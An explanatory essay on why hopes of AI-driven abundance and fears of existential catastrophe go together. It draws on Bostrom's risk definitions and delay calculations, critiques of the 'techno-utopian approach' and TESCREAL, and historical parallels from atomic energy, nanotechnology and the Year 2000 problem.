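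## Why do the same people often hold both views?

Some writers, such as Vinge and Amodei, take both the hope and the fear seriously. The hope and the fear both start from the belief that the technology will be extremely powerful. The knowledge of the human body that would let a machine cure every disease would also let it cause new ones.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an example from genetics. Researchers in Australia trying to control mice with a virus that would make them infertile accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. Advances in the same field also lead to better cures and vaccines. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom states the general principle that as human powers grow, so does the scale of their consequences, "positive and negative".

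Belief in disaster and belief in abundance tend to rise together because both outcomes depend on superintelligence arriving. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance of superintelligence this century and, if it arrives, a 25% chance of disaster and a 50% chance of abundance. The overall chances are then 10% for disaster and 20% for abundance. If a run of impressive new models raises the 40% to 80%, both overall chances double. Evidence about whether people can control such machines instead makes one outcome more likely and the other less likely.

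People who believe in the utopia have good reason to take the danger seriously, because destroying is usually easier than curing. A machine that can cure all diseases could almost certainly design a plague. Belief in the danger gives much less reason to expect the utopia, since a machine that can design a plague may still be a long way from curing cancer. Nuclear weapons, for example, might end civilisation, but they bring nobody closer to immortality. A technology's power alone is not enough to establish how likely either outcome is.

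### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

Bostrom's definition ties the two together more tightly, because he measures the catastrophe against the future that it would prevent. In 2002 he defined an existential risk as one that could either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he specified that he meant its potential for desirable development, and he divided the risks into four classes:

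- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for example because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity but wastes most of the value it could have had. One example is a rich civilisation of machines that have no consciousness.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity in good condition and later loses its prospects for good.

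Technological maturity means economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Bostrom points out that identifying the first two classes, extinction and stagnation, requires no moral judgement, since in principle anyone could observe that people had died out or stopped advancing. But ranking stagnation with extinction does require a moral judgement, because it makes sense only if the future people missed would have been enormously better than the one they got.

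"Humanity" in this definition means any intelligent life that originated on Earth, so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without any catastrophe if people changed themselves into some better kind of being. Bostrom thinks that permanently losing the chance to make such a change might itself be a catastrophe. Many people alive today would like to see the new world for themselves. Bostrom noted in 2002 that if a desirable future has to include them, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead. He left open whether a desirable future must include them.

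Bostrom uses a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how much extinction would destroy. Parfit imagined peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the greatest difference was between the two wars, because survivors of the first could rebuild and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. He believed most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people were alive at any time over those billion years, and each lived about a century, there would be 10^16 lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save a hundred million lives on average.

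The lives in Bostrom's smaller estimate could be ordinary ones, no better than today's. Only his larger estimate, of 10^52 lives, requires utopian technology, since it assumes that people will colonise space and that minds will run on computers.

### Existential hope

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, two of Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford, found in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) that his definition works poorly for partial losses. They imagine that a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. It would be odd to deny that this is an existential catastrophe. But if people do escape, the loss was not permanent, so under Bostrom's definition no existential catastrophe occurred.

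They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and humanity has an 80% chance of staying free. The expected value is 80. If the regime takes power and the chance of escape is 5%, the expected value drops to 5, which is a catastrophe whether or not anyone escapes later. If people do escape and recover their old prospects, the expected value climbs back to 80.

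Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a large rise of this kind an "existential eucatastrophe", and suggest the origin of life as a past example. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden turn for the better that often comes at the end of a fairy tale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "existential hope" to mean the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, whereas Singler uses the phrase for a mood. They observe that under Bostrom's definition, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe "is itself a catastrophe", because Bostrom compares every outcome with the best one humanity could reach.

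Hope and fear thus concern gains and losses on the same scale, and anyone who thinks these could be very large has reason to care about both. The new definition leaves "value" open, so in principle it also works for someone whose ideal future has no advanced technology. Philosophers have not settled on this definition, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, still treats the choice between lost potential and lost expected value as an open question.

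### The astronomical waste calculation

If the future could be so good, every year of delay looks expensive. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates the cost by working out how many lives the stars could support:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10^13 stars.
2. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation could run about 10^42 computer operations per second on the power of each star, or 10^55 in total.
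3. A human brain performs at most about 10^17 operations per second, so these computers could simulate 10^38 human minds at once.
4. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay costs 10^38 lives, which is roughly 10^29 every second.

Even if all the people were biological, with ten billion of them around each star, the loss would be over 10^13 lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor moving as fast as possible. A delay removes only the beginning of a very long future, whereas extinction removes all of it. He states that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, though he doesn't write out the steps.

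Let *T* be the number of years that the good future could last, *v* the value it would produce each year, and *p* the probability of reaching it. The expected value is *p* × *v* × *T*. Now suppose that waiting *d* years would raise the probability by one percentage point. The expected value becomes (*p* + 0.01) × *v* × (*T* − *d*). The two are equal when

*d* = 0.01 × *T* / (*p* + 0.01)

Galaxies last for billions of years, so *T* can be set at one billion years. Since no probability can be greater than 1, *d* is at least 10 million years. If the chance of success after the delay is only 50%, *d* is 20 million years.

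The answer does not depend on the annual value *v*, so it is the same for 10^38 simulated minds as for a few billion farmers, provided that the future lasts equally long. The best-known number in *Astronomical Waste* therefore holds without an astronomical population, as long as people in the distant future count as much as people now and the future produces value at a steady rate.

Waiting 10 million years would carry its own risk, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-off danger of launching artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can match humans at most intellectual tasks) with other dangers that accumulate while people wait. Waiting makes sense only while safety work improves the odds faster than those other dangers worsen them. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few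 per cent could become rational for humanity to take.

### When only people now alive count

A person-affecting view of ethics gives a very different answer, because it holds that extinction is bad for what it does to people who exist and that those who are never born lose nothing. Bostrom considered this view briefly in 2003. Extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each living person, a disaster on the same general scale as world poverty or disease. But if new technology might let people now alive live for an extremely long time, they would need it to arrive before they died, so speed would matter as well as safety.

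In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models this trade-off. Some writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a patient with a fatal heart condition, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

In the simplest version, people launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries about 0.07% of healthy people of that age die each year, and if the rate never rose they would live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

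(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A second version allows people to wait while researchers make the technology safer. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The probability of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*. Life expectancy is greatest if people wait for

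*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or launch at once if the formula gives zero or less. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
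| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety work progresses quickly and pointless if it makes no progress. Rearranging the formula shows that people who cared only about their own life expectancy should stop waiting when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, that threshold is about 19%, so they would accept nearly a one in five chance that everyone dies.

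In the same model, removing one percentage point of risk adds 14 years to life expectancy, which is 1% of 1,400. Each year of waiting reduces life expectancy by about 34 years, because everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch and missing 1,400 years. That is an expected loss of 35 years, minus the year they live while waiting. So when the risk is already low, removing one percentage point justifies a delay of about five months, compared with 10 million years in *Astronomical Waste*. Andreessen's charge that delay kills relies on a similar calculation, though he gives no figure for the chance of disaster.

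The 97% limit in the simplest version depends heavily on how much people value those 1,400 years. Some people care less about a year of life the further off it is. If they discount the future by 3% a year, and life after the launch is longer but no better, the limit drops to about 44%. A cure for ageing that did not require superintelligence would also change the answer. Bostrom suggests that if people could foresee such a cure arriving within a few years, a launch in 50 years' time might be best.

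The comparison with surgery is also flawed, because a patient decides about his own operation, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk, including those who had refused. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. Relatedly, Binder argues that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should, so spreading better safety techniques may not always reduce the danger.

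Bostrom condenses his findings into the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would reach the capability quickly and then pause, often for months or a few years, while they studied the finished system. He does not think that any particular policy follows, partly because a clumsy pause could push the work into secret military programmes or turn into a permanent ban. He also leaves future generations out of the model, so he has not withdrawn the argument of 2003. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that he should have put his "central load-bearing assumptions up front", and another asked how much more prominent they could be than in the title. (The subtitle is "Mundane Considerations for Existing People".)

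### Cremer and Kemp on the "techno-utopian approach"

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, have argued since a 2021 paper that their field should stop defining existential risk by reference to utopia. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), they call the dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and find three beliefs in it: transhumanism; total utilitarianism, which holds that the more happy lives there are, the better, no matter whose they are; and strong longtermism, the view that the best choice is sometimes the one with the best effects on the very distant future.

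Few people hold all three. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Under Bostrom's definition, a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just like one that died in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree.

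They also object to how Bostrom uses expected value. If he multiplies a tiny probability by a large enough number of future lives, almost any precaution seems justified. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet still has a higher expected value than keeping it.

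Their most practical complaint is that the approach allows only two outcomes, technological maturity or catastrophe, so refusing to build a dangerous technology counts as failure. They quote Bostrom's remark that without technology "our chances of avoiding existential risk would therefore be nil". They suspect this is one reason why researchers have preferred to steer technology, by developing the protective kinds first, and have seldom asked how to stop the dangerous kinds.

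The definition rules out permanently giving up a technology that humanity needs to reach maturity, but it allows a very long ban. By the 2003 calculation, and leaving other dangers aside, a thousand-year ban would be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban with no time limit, but Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after genetically engineered geniuses have helped to make it safe. People who share the utopian hope can therefore be among the strongest supporters of a ban.

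Cremer and Kemp propose separating questions that the definition combines. Scientists can study how likely a global catastrophe or human extinction is without first deciding what an ideal future would look like. Combining these questions also causes confusion about published estimates. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years includes permanent dystopias and collapses that leave survivors, but journalists repeatedly report it as the chance of extinction.

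### The TESCREAL argument

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why so many companies want to build AGI. Their acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. Extropianism was an early transhumanist movement, singularitarians want to bring about a good singularity, and cosmists hope intelligence will spread through space. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to try to do as much good as possible.

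Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They believe the old eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people are still widespread in the movement to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because people can test such systems properly.

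They explain the link between hope and fear differently, arguing that both belong to one ideology. Their argument covers a great many people who disagree with one another, and a summary by Globaia includes the caveat that not everyone associated with the seven ideologies holds all the views in question. The argument may well explain why certain founders and donors wanted AGI, but it is less convincing about the fear, which is older than most of the seven ideologies. Turing gave his warning in 1951, whereas Globaia dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s.

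Even a correct history of the builders' motives would not show that their machines are harmless. Gebru and Torres's recommendation to build systems with one defined task doesn't depend on that history either, because such a system is easier to test than one meant to do everything. Someone who feared extinction could support the same recommendation.

### Which claims about risk need the utopia?

Extinction would be terrible for people now alive, whatever anyone thinks about the far future. With more than eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to over 80 million expected deaths, more than the roughly 62 million people who die each year from all causes. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He calls the case for acceleration, including Bostrom's, abhorrent in present circumstances.

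Many moral theories give reasons to worry about human extinction. Bostrom cites Robert Adams, who rejects utilitarianism and regards the future of humanity as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Cremer and Kemp, who agree that a wide range of theories support this concern, cite Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who considers extinction wrong because of the suffering it could cause, not because of the lives it would prevent. They reject the field's transhumanist basis but still want more research on extinction, so concern about extinction is separable from transhumanism.

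The table sorts the main claims by whether they would survive if no technology ever brought a utopia.

| Claim | What it needs | Does it need the utopia? |
|---|---|---|
| AI could kill everyone | Great power, and reasons to expect misuse or loss of control | No |
| Extinction would be one of the worst possible events | The value of lives that people already have | No |
| Killing everyone is far worse than killing 99% | The value of future people | No, ordinary lives are enough |
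| One percentage point less risk is worth 10 million years of delay | A very long future that counts fully | No |
| Almost any reduction in risk, however small, outweighs saving a billion lives | Vast numbers of future minds | Yes |
| Permanent stagnation is comparable to extinction | A mature civilisation far better than ours | Yes |
| A 90% risk of extinction can be worth taking | Centuries of extra life for people now alive | Yes |

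The claim about saving a billion lives depends on the size of the utopia. If 10^16 ordinary lives are at stake, a policy would have to reduce the risk by at least a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point to match saving a billion lives for certain. That is a small reduction, but a government could reasonably ask for evidence that the policy would achieve it. If 10^52 lives are at stake, a reduction 10^36 times smaller would be enough, and no one could ever find out whether a policy had achieved it.

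## What happened with earlier technologies described this way?

People predicted both paradise and ruin from atomic energy decades before anyone could release it, and they later made similar predictions about nanotechnology. Enough time has passed to compare many of these predictions with what happened.

### Atomic energy before the bomb

The British chemist Frederick Soddy and Ernest Rutherford had shown that radioactive elements give off energy as they change into other elements. In *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), a book of popular lectures, Soddy wrote that ordinary matter held immense energy, which people could use once they learned to change one element into another at will. He admitted that nobody knew how to begin and that success was "no doubt, far off".

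In his best-known passage, Soddy wondered whether legends like that of the philosopher's stone, which was said to both transmute metals and prolong life, preserved the memory of a lost race that had mastered the atom. That race could have thawed the poles and made the world "one smiling Garden of Eden", but "a single mistake" could have put nature back in control and left humanity to start again from the bottom. He suggested that the story of the Fall of Man might record such a disaster. Soddy derived paradise and catastrophe from the same power, much as Good's argument about machines allows for both.

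H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914) moved this Eden into the future. Wells dedicated the novel to Soddy's book and acknowledged taking long passages from it. A chemist discovers how to release atomic energy in 1933, and twenty years later the first atomic engines come into use, making their owners rich and putting millions of miners and steelworkers out of work. War breaks out in 1956. Aircraft drop atomic bombs that go on exploding for years, and by the spring of 1959 nearly two hundred places are burning. The surviving rulers form a world government, which seizes all the atomic material and finds that it can feed and house everyone without requiring work in return.

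Wells's novel follows the ancient pattern of ordeal and renewal more fully than any of the six AI texts, because the catastrophe actually happens and the new world depends on it. By 1921 Wells was less hopeful. In a new preface, he wrote that he had imagined an "epidemic of sanity" among the world's leaders, but that the First World War had produced only a weak League of Nations. He still thought that separate sovereign states would bring disaster after disaster and might destroy humanity.

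Soddy publicly warned of atomic war in 1915, the year after the novel appeared. In *From Alchemy to Atomic War*, Sclove counts science fiction, religion, alchemy, politics and Soddy's own research among the sources of Soddy's foresight.

The novel also influenced Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist. In 1933 he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which particles from one nucleus set off a reaction in others. He applied for a patent the next year but wanted it kept secret because he feared the weapon it could lead to. doc.surf's article on *The World Set Free* quotes his explanation that he knew what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H.G. Wells". By 1939 he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and he wanted his own side to have one. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed, and it helped start the American bomb programme.

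### *One World or None*

American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, eleven years before the date of Wells's war. Scientists from the bomb project soon founded the Federation of American Scientists, which published *One World or None* in 1946. The one-dollar paperback, with essays by Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr and others, sold 100,000 copies.

Time's review that year, *World War III Preview*, recommended the book to Americans "who would like to die a natural death". In the book, one bomb over Manhattan would kill 300,000 people, and none of the contributors thought an effective defence was possible. The physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe thought that almost any industrial nation could start making bombs in about five years, because there was no essential secret to steal. The physicist Edward Condon warned that saboteurs could hide a bomb under the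 counter of a sweet shop, and that only a police state could guard against this.

The title offered two outcomes, world government or destruction. Einstein had argued in November 1945 that war was inevitable "as long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power", according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World Government* describes the slogan as the leading conviction of scientists, journalists and politicians about the new world the bomb had created.

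Sixty years later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007) rated its founders' technical predictions highly. Louis Ridenour foresaw cruise missiles and the great difficulty of missile defence, and the claims that there was no secret to the bomb and no defence against it still held. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, even sooner than Seitz and Bethe had suggested. The political predictions were less accurate. None of the contributors foresaw that two superpowers would divide the world between them and deter each other for four decades, and few people in 2007 thought world government necessary or desirable.

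### Arsenals and near misses

Governments tried a milder version of the scientists' remedy. In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Later agreements were more modest. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, while those that had them promised to work towards disarmament. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped, though American promises to defend allies and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged countries from building their own.

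The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks armaments, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that 12,187 remained in January 2026, with 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert, mostly in Russia and the United States. It expects the long decline to reverse. The last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range weapons expired in February 2026. The philosopher Günther Anders called the nuclear age the last age, however long it lasts, because the danger has no natural end.

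Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but several people have come close. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002. Their causes include a faulty computer chip, a training tape that officers mistook for a real attack and a Norwegian research rocket. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) gives two of his reasons: under Soviet doctrine, a first strike would involve far more missiles, and the system could not find the missiles' trails.

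Experts disagree about how close some of these incidents came to war. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021) quotes an official American review, which found that intelligence agencies had given too little weight to the possibility that Soviet fears were real, and so gave the president assessments that understated the risk. But the historian Simon Miles called his 2020 article on the subject "The War Scare that Wasn't". Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) cites both his article and a book that says the exercise almost triggered a nuclear war.

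Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, and that people sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying procedure. One officer's doubts about the data would be hard to rely on as a safeguard for another eighty years, although someone could take comfort from the fact that every false alarm on their list ended without a launch.

### Electricity "too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the most famous utopian prediction about atomic energy in a 1954 speech to science writers. He said it was not too much to expect that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected them to know of great famines only from history, travel fast and safely by air and sea, and live far longer as doctors came to understand ageing. Seventy years later, Altman and Andreessen promised intelligence "too cheap to meter".

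Defenders of nuclear power have argued that Strauss meant fusion, which joins light nuclei, and not fission, which splits heavy ones and powers existing nuclear stations. Fusion research was still secret, so he could not have named it. The historian Thomas Wellock checked Strauss's papers about the speech for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter* and found no sign of fusion. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he repeated the prediction, adding that the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

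The electricity industry disliked the phrase from the beginning. The president of one utility called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if uranium were free, people would still have to pay for the power stations and the wires. *Electrical World*, a trade magazine, called the idea a "delusion". Strauss had told his audience that he was speaking for himself, since a serious government body should not make predictions.

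Professional forecasters did not promise a utopia, but they were badly wrong too. In *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, Goodman and Krymm (1975) expected the world to have 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, nearly 40% of all generating capacity. Actual nuclear capacity was about 360 gigawatts in 2002 (Bodansky, 2004), a tenth of their forecast. They had seen capacity grow from almost nothing to 92 gigawatts in twenty years, and the price of oil had just quadrupled. They also knew that financing, safety worries and public opposition could slow construction, and they showed how much earlier forecasts had varied. The table gives successive forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980, in gigawatts.

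| Year of forecast | 1962 | 1964 | 1966 | 1967 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity expected in 1980 | 40 | 75 | 95 | 145 | 150 | 151 | 132 | 102 |

The United States had about 52 gigawatts in 1980, so the oldest forecast was the closest. Later forecasters had more information, but much of it came from a boom in orders that did not last.

Nuclear power stations supplied 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, down from about 17% in the mid-1990s, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). The association is an industry body, but RenewEconomy gives nearly the same figures from a separate annual report on the industry. Nuclear power's share fell because other sources grew faster, though its total output reached a record in 2025. Producing the same electricity from gas would add about 1.25 billion tonnes of carbon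 dioxide emissions each year. Avoiding those emissions is a large benefit that Strauss did not mention.

### Drexler's assemblers and grey goo

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, published the founding book of visionary nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation*, in 1986. He proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would build objects by placing atoms and molecules exactly where the designer wanted them. Living cells already build proteins from instructions, so he reasoned that engineers could build similar but far more versatile machinery. Assemblers could make nearly anything, including more assemblers, from cheap raw materials. Related machines would repair human cells one by one, curing disease and reversing ageing.

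The abundance depends on self-replication, and so does the danger. Drexler imagined an assembler that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy does the same, the number after *t* seconds is

*N* = 2^(*t*/1,000)

After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 68 billion assemblers. With enough chemicals, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but Drexler noted that they would run out first. Assemblers that could feed on living matter would consume a great deal of it before running out. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He called this the "gray goo" problem.

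Drexler did not think people could stop nanotechnology everywhere, so he recommended that careful democracies develop it first, in sealed laboratories, and prepare defences against dangerous replicators. Amodei's plan for AI is similar and has the same weakness, because a race to be first leaves less time for care.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, took the warning to a much wider audience in April 2000 with his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. A conversation with Kurzweil had alarmed him. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect, because their products might replicate, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Small groups might also be able to use them without rare materials or large factories. He recommended "relinquishment", or giving up research into the most dangerous technologies.

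Governments funded nanotechnology instead. The United States had announced a national programme a few months before Joy's essay and was soon spending over a billion dollars a year on it. Most of the money went to new materials, electronics and medicine, and very little to anything like an assembler.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that assemblers were impossible. He said the "fingers" of such a machine would be too fat to work in the tiny space where a chemical reaction happens, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom, and pointed to enzymes as evidence that molecular machines can guide reactions. In their last published exchange, in 2003, Smalley accused Drexler and his followers of having "scared our children". In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that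 nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing systems might become.

In Britain, newspapers reported in 2003 that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, and the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), covered self-replicating machines in a short annex and found no evidence that anyone was close to making them. It treated ordinary nanoparticles and nanotubes as a much greater concern, because people might breathe them in and some are shaped like asbestos fibres. It recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances even if they had already approved the same chemical in larger pieces, and that factories and laboratories handle them as hazardous until tests showed otherwise. The European Union later required cosmetics makers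 to mark nanomaterials on their labels. The fear of grey goo probably helped draw official attention to a smaller risk that was already present.

Drexler revised his warning that summer. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix explained that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators. A "nanofactory" could sit on a desk, take in special chemicals and follow instructions from outside. It could build another nanofactory, so production could still grow exponentially, but neither could function in the wild. A runaway replicator would be difficult to make and could not arise by accident. Phoenix and Drexler worried more about deliberate misuse, such as an arms race with cheap new weapons. They kept the promise of abundance and the fear of catastrophe, but dropped the runaway replicator, the most vivid version of that fear.

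Nobody has built a nanofactory in the forty years since *Engines of Creation*. Nanotechnology now mostly means materials with very fine structures, such as the fatty particles that carry the active ingredient in some Covid-19 vaccines. We can therefore infer little from the absence of grey goo about whether assemblers would be safe. The nuclear case is different, because the power that Soddy imagined did arrive.

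### Did the warnings prevent anything?

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have been wrong, or it may have been right and people acted on it. The outcome alone doesn't show which. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) describes 75 years of scientific and political movements that "worked to avert disaster". It is much easier to document their work than to prove that a disaster would have happened without it.

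The Year 2000 problem is the standard example. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers warned of failures in banks, power grids and hospitals, and a few people predicted the collapse of civilisation and stockpiled food. By common estimates, governments and companies spent at least $300 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

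Some faults got through. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave over 150 of them wrong results about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Programmers had found and fixed many similar faults in advance, so the repairs prevented some harm. But countries such as Italy and Russia, which started late and spent much less, also had few serious failures. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because those countries relied less on old computer systems and could use repairs that others had already paid for. The engineers were probably right about the faults, while people who predicted collapse probably overestimated how far the damage would spread.

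Historians can't compare our world with one in which nobody warned about nuclear war, so they have to examine the events themselves. Bennett, who writes about using case studies to assess nuclear risk, recommends "process tracing", which means following the chain of decisions to see what led towards the use of a weapon or away from it. Szilard's secrecy about his patent can be traced to a warning, since he said the novel was the reason. Petrov gave technical reasons for doubting the alarm, so the method doesn't link his decision to earlier warnings. The long peace between the superpowers is harder to trace, because fear of nuclear war was only one of many things that helped to produce the treaties and the policy of deterrence.

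Grey goo has not appeared, probably because assemblers were difficult to build and most chemists were not trying to build them. Prevention is a weak explanation, since researchers did not abandon a nearly finished assembler and Joy's call to relinquish the research had little effect on funding.

### Few cases, and only survivors to study them

Two or three examples are a very small sample, and people choose them because they already know how the stories ended. Other examples would give a different picture. In 1801 Edward Jenner, who developed vaccination, predicted that it would end in the "annihilation" of smallpox. That was a utopian claim about a single disease, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated. By contrast, nobody gave an apocalyptic account of chlorofluorocarbons when manufacturers introduced them as safe refrigerants around 1930, but in 1974 chemists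 found that they could destroy the ozone layer. A fair test would require a list of all the dramatic predictions people made about technology, including the forgotten ones, and no one has such a list.

The record of past catastrophes has another gap, because nobody is left to write history after an extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom named this gap the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Suppose that a certain kind of catastrophe had a probability *P* of happening during some past period, and that people had a probability *Q* of surviving it. Among the worlds that still contain people, the share with such a catastrophe in their past is

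*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, the chance that survivors will find the catastrophe in their past is about 9%. Survivors who judged the danger by how often it appeared in their history would therefore estimate it at about 9% instead of 50%. If *Q* is zero, survivors will never find such a catastrophe in their past, however likely it was.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), disputes the claim that history misleads us about the risk of catastrophe because only survivors can study it. People were more likely to survive if the danger was small, so their survival is still evidence that it was small. That evidence can be weak, however. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one would be 0.99^81, or about 44%. If the risk were 0.1% a year, the chance would be about 92%.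 The absence of nuclear war over that period therefore only about doubles the odds of the lower figure relative to the higher one. A risk of 1% a year would still add up to a 63% chance of nuclear war over the next century.

The anthropic shadow matters less for nuclear war than for total extinction. Most imaginable nuclear wars would leave survivors, some of whom would write about the war, so the absence of one from the history books is fairly good evidence that none has happened. For a superintelligence that killed everyone, *Q*, the probability of survival, would be zero. There would also be no record of such a catastrophe before anyone had built the machine, whether or not it was going to be safe.

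### Which predictions held up?

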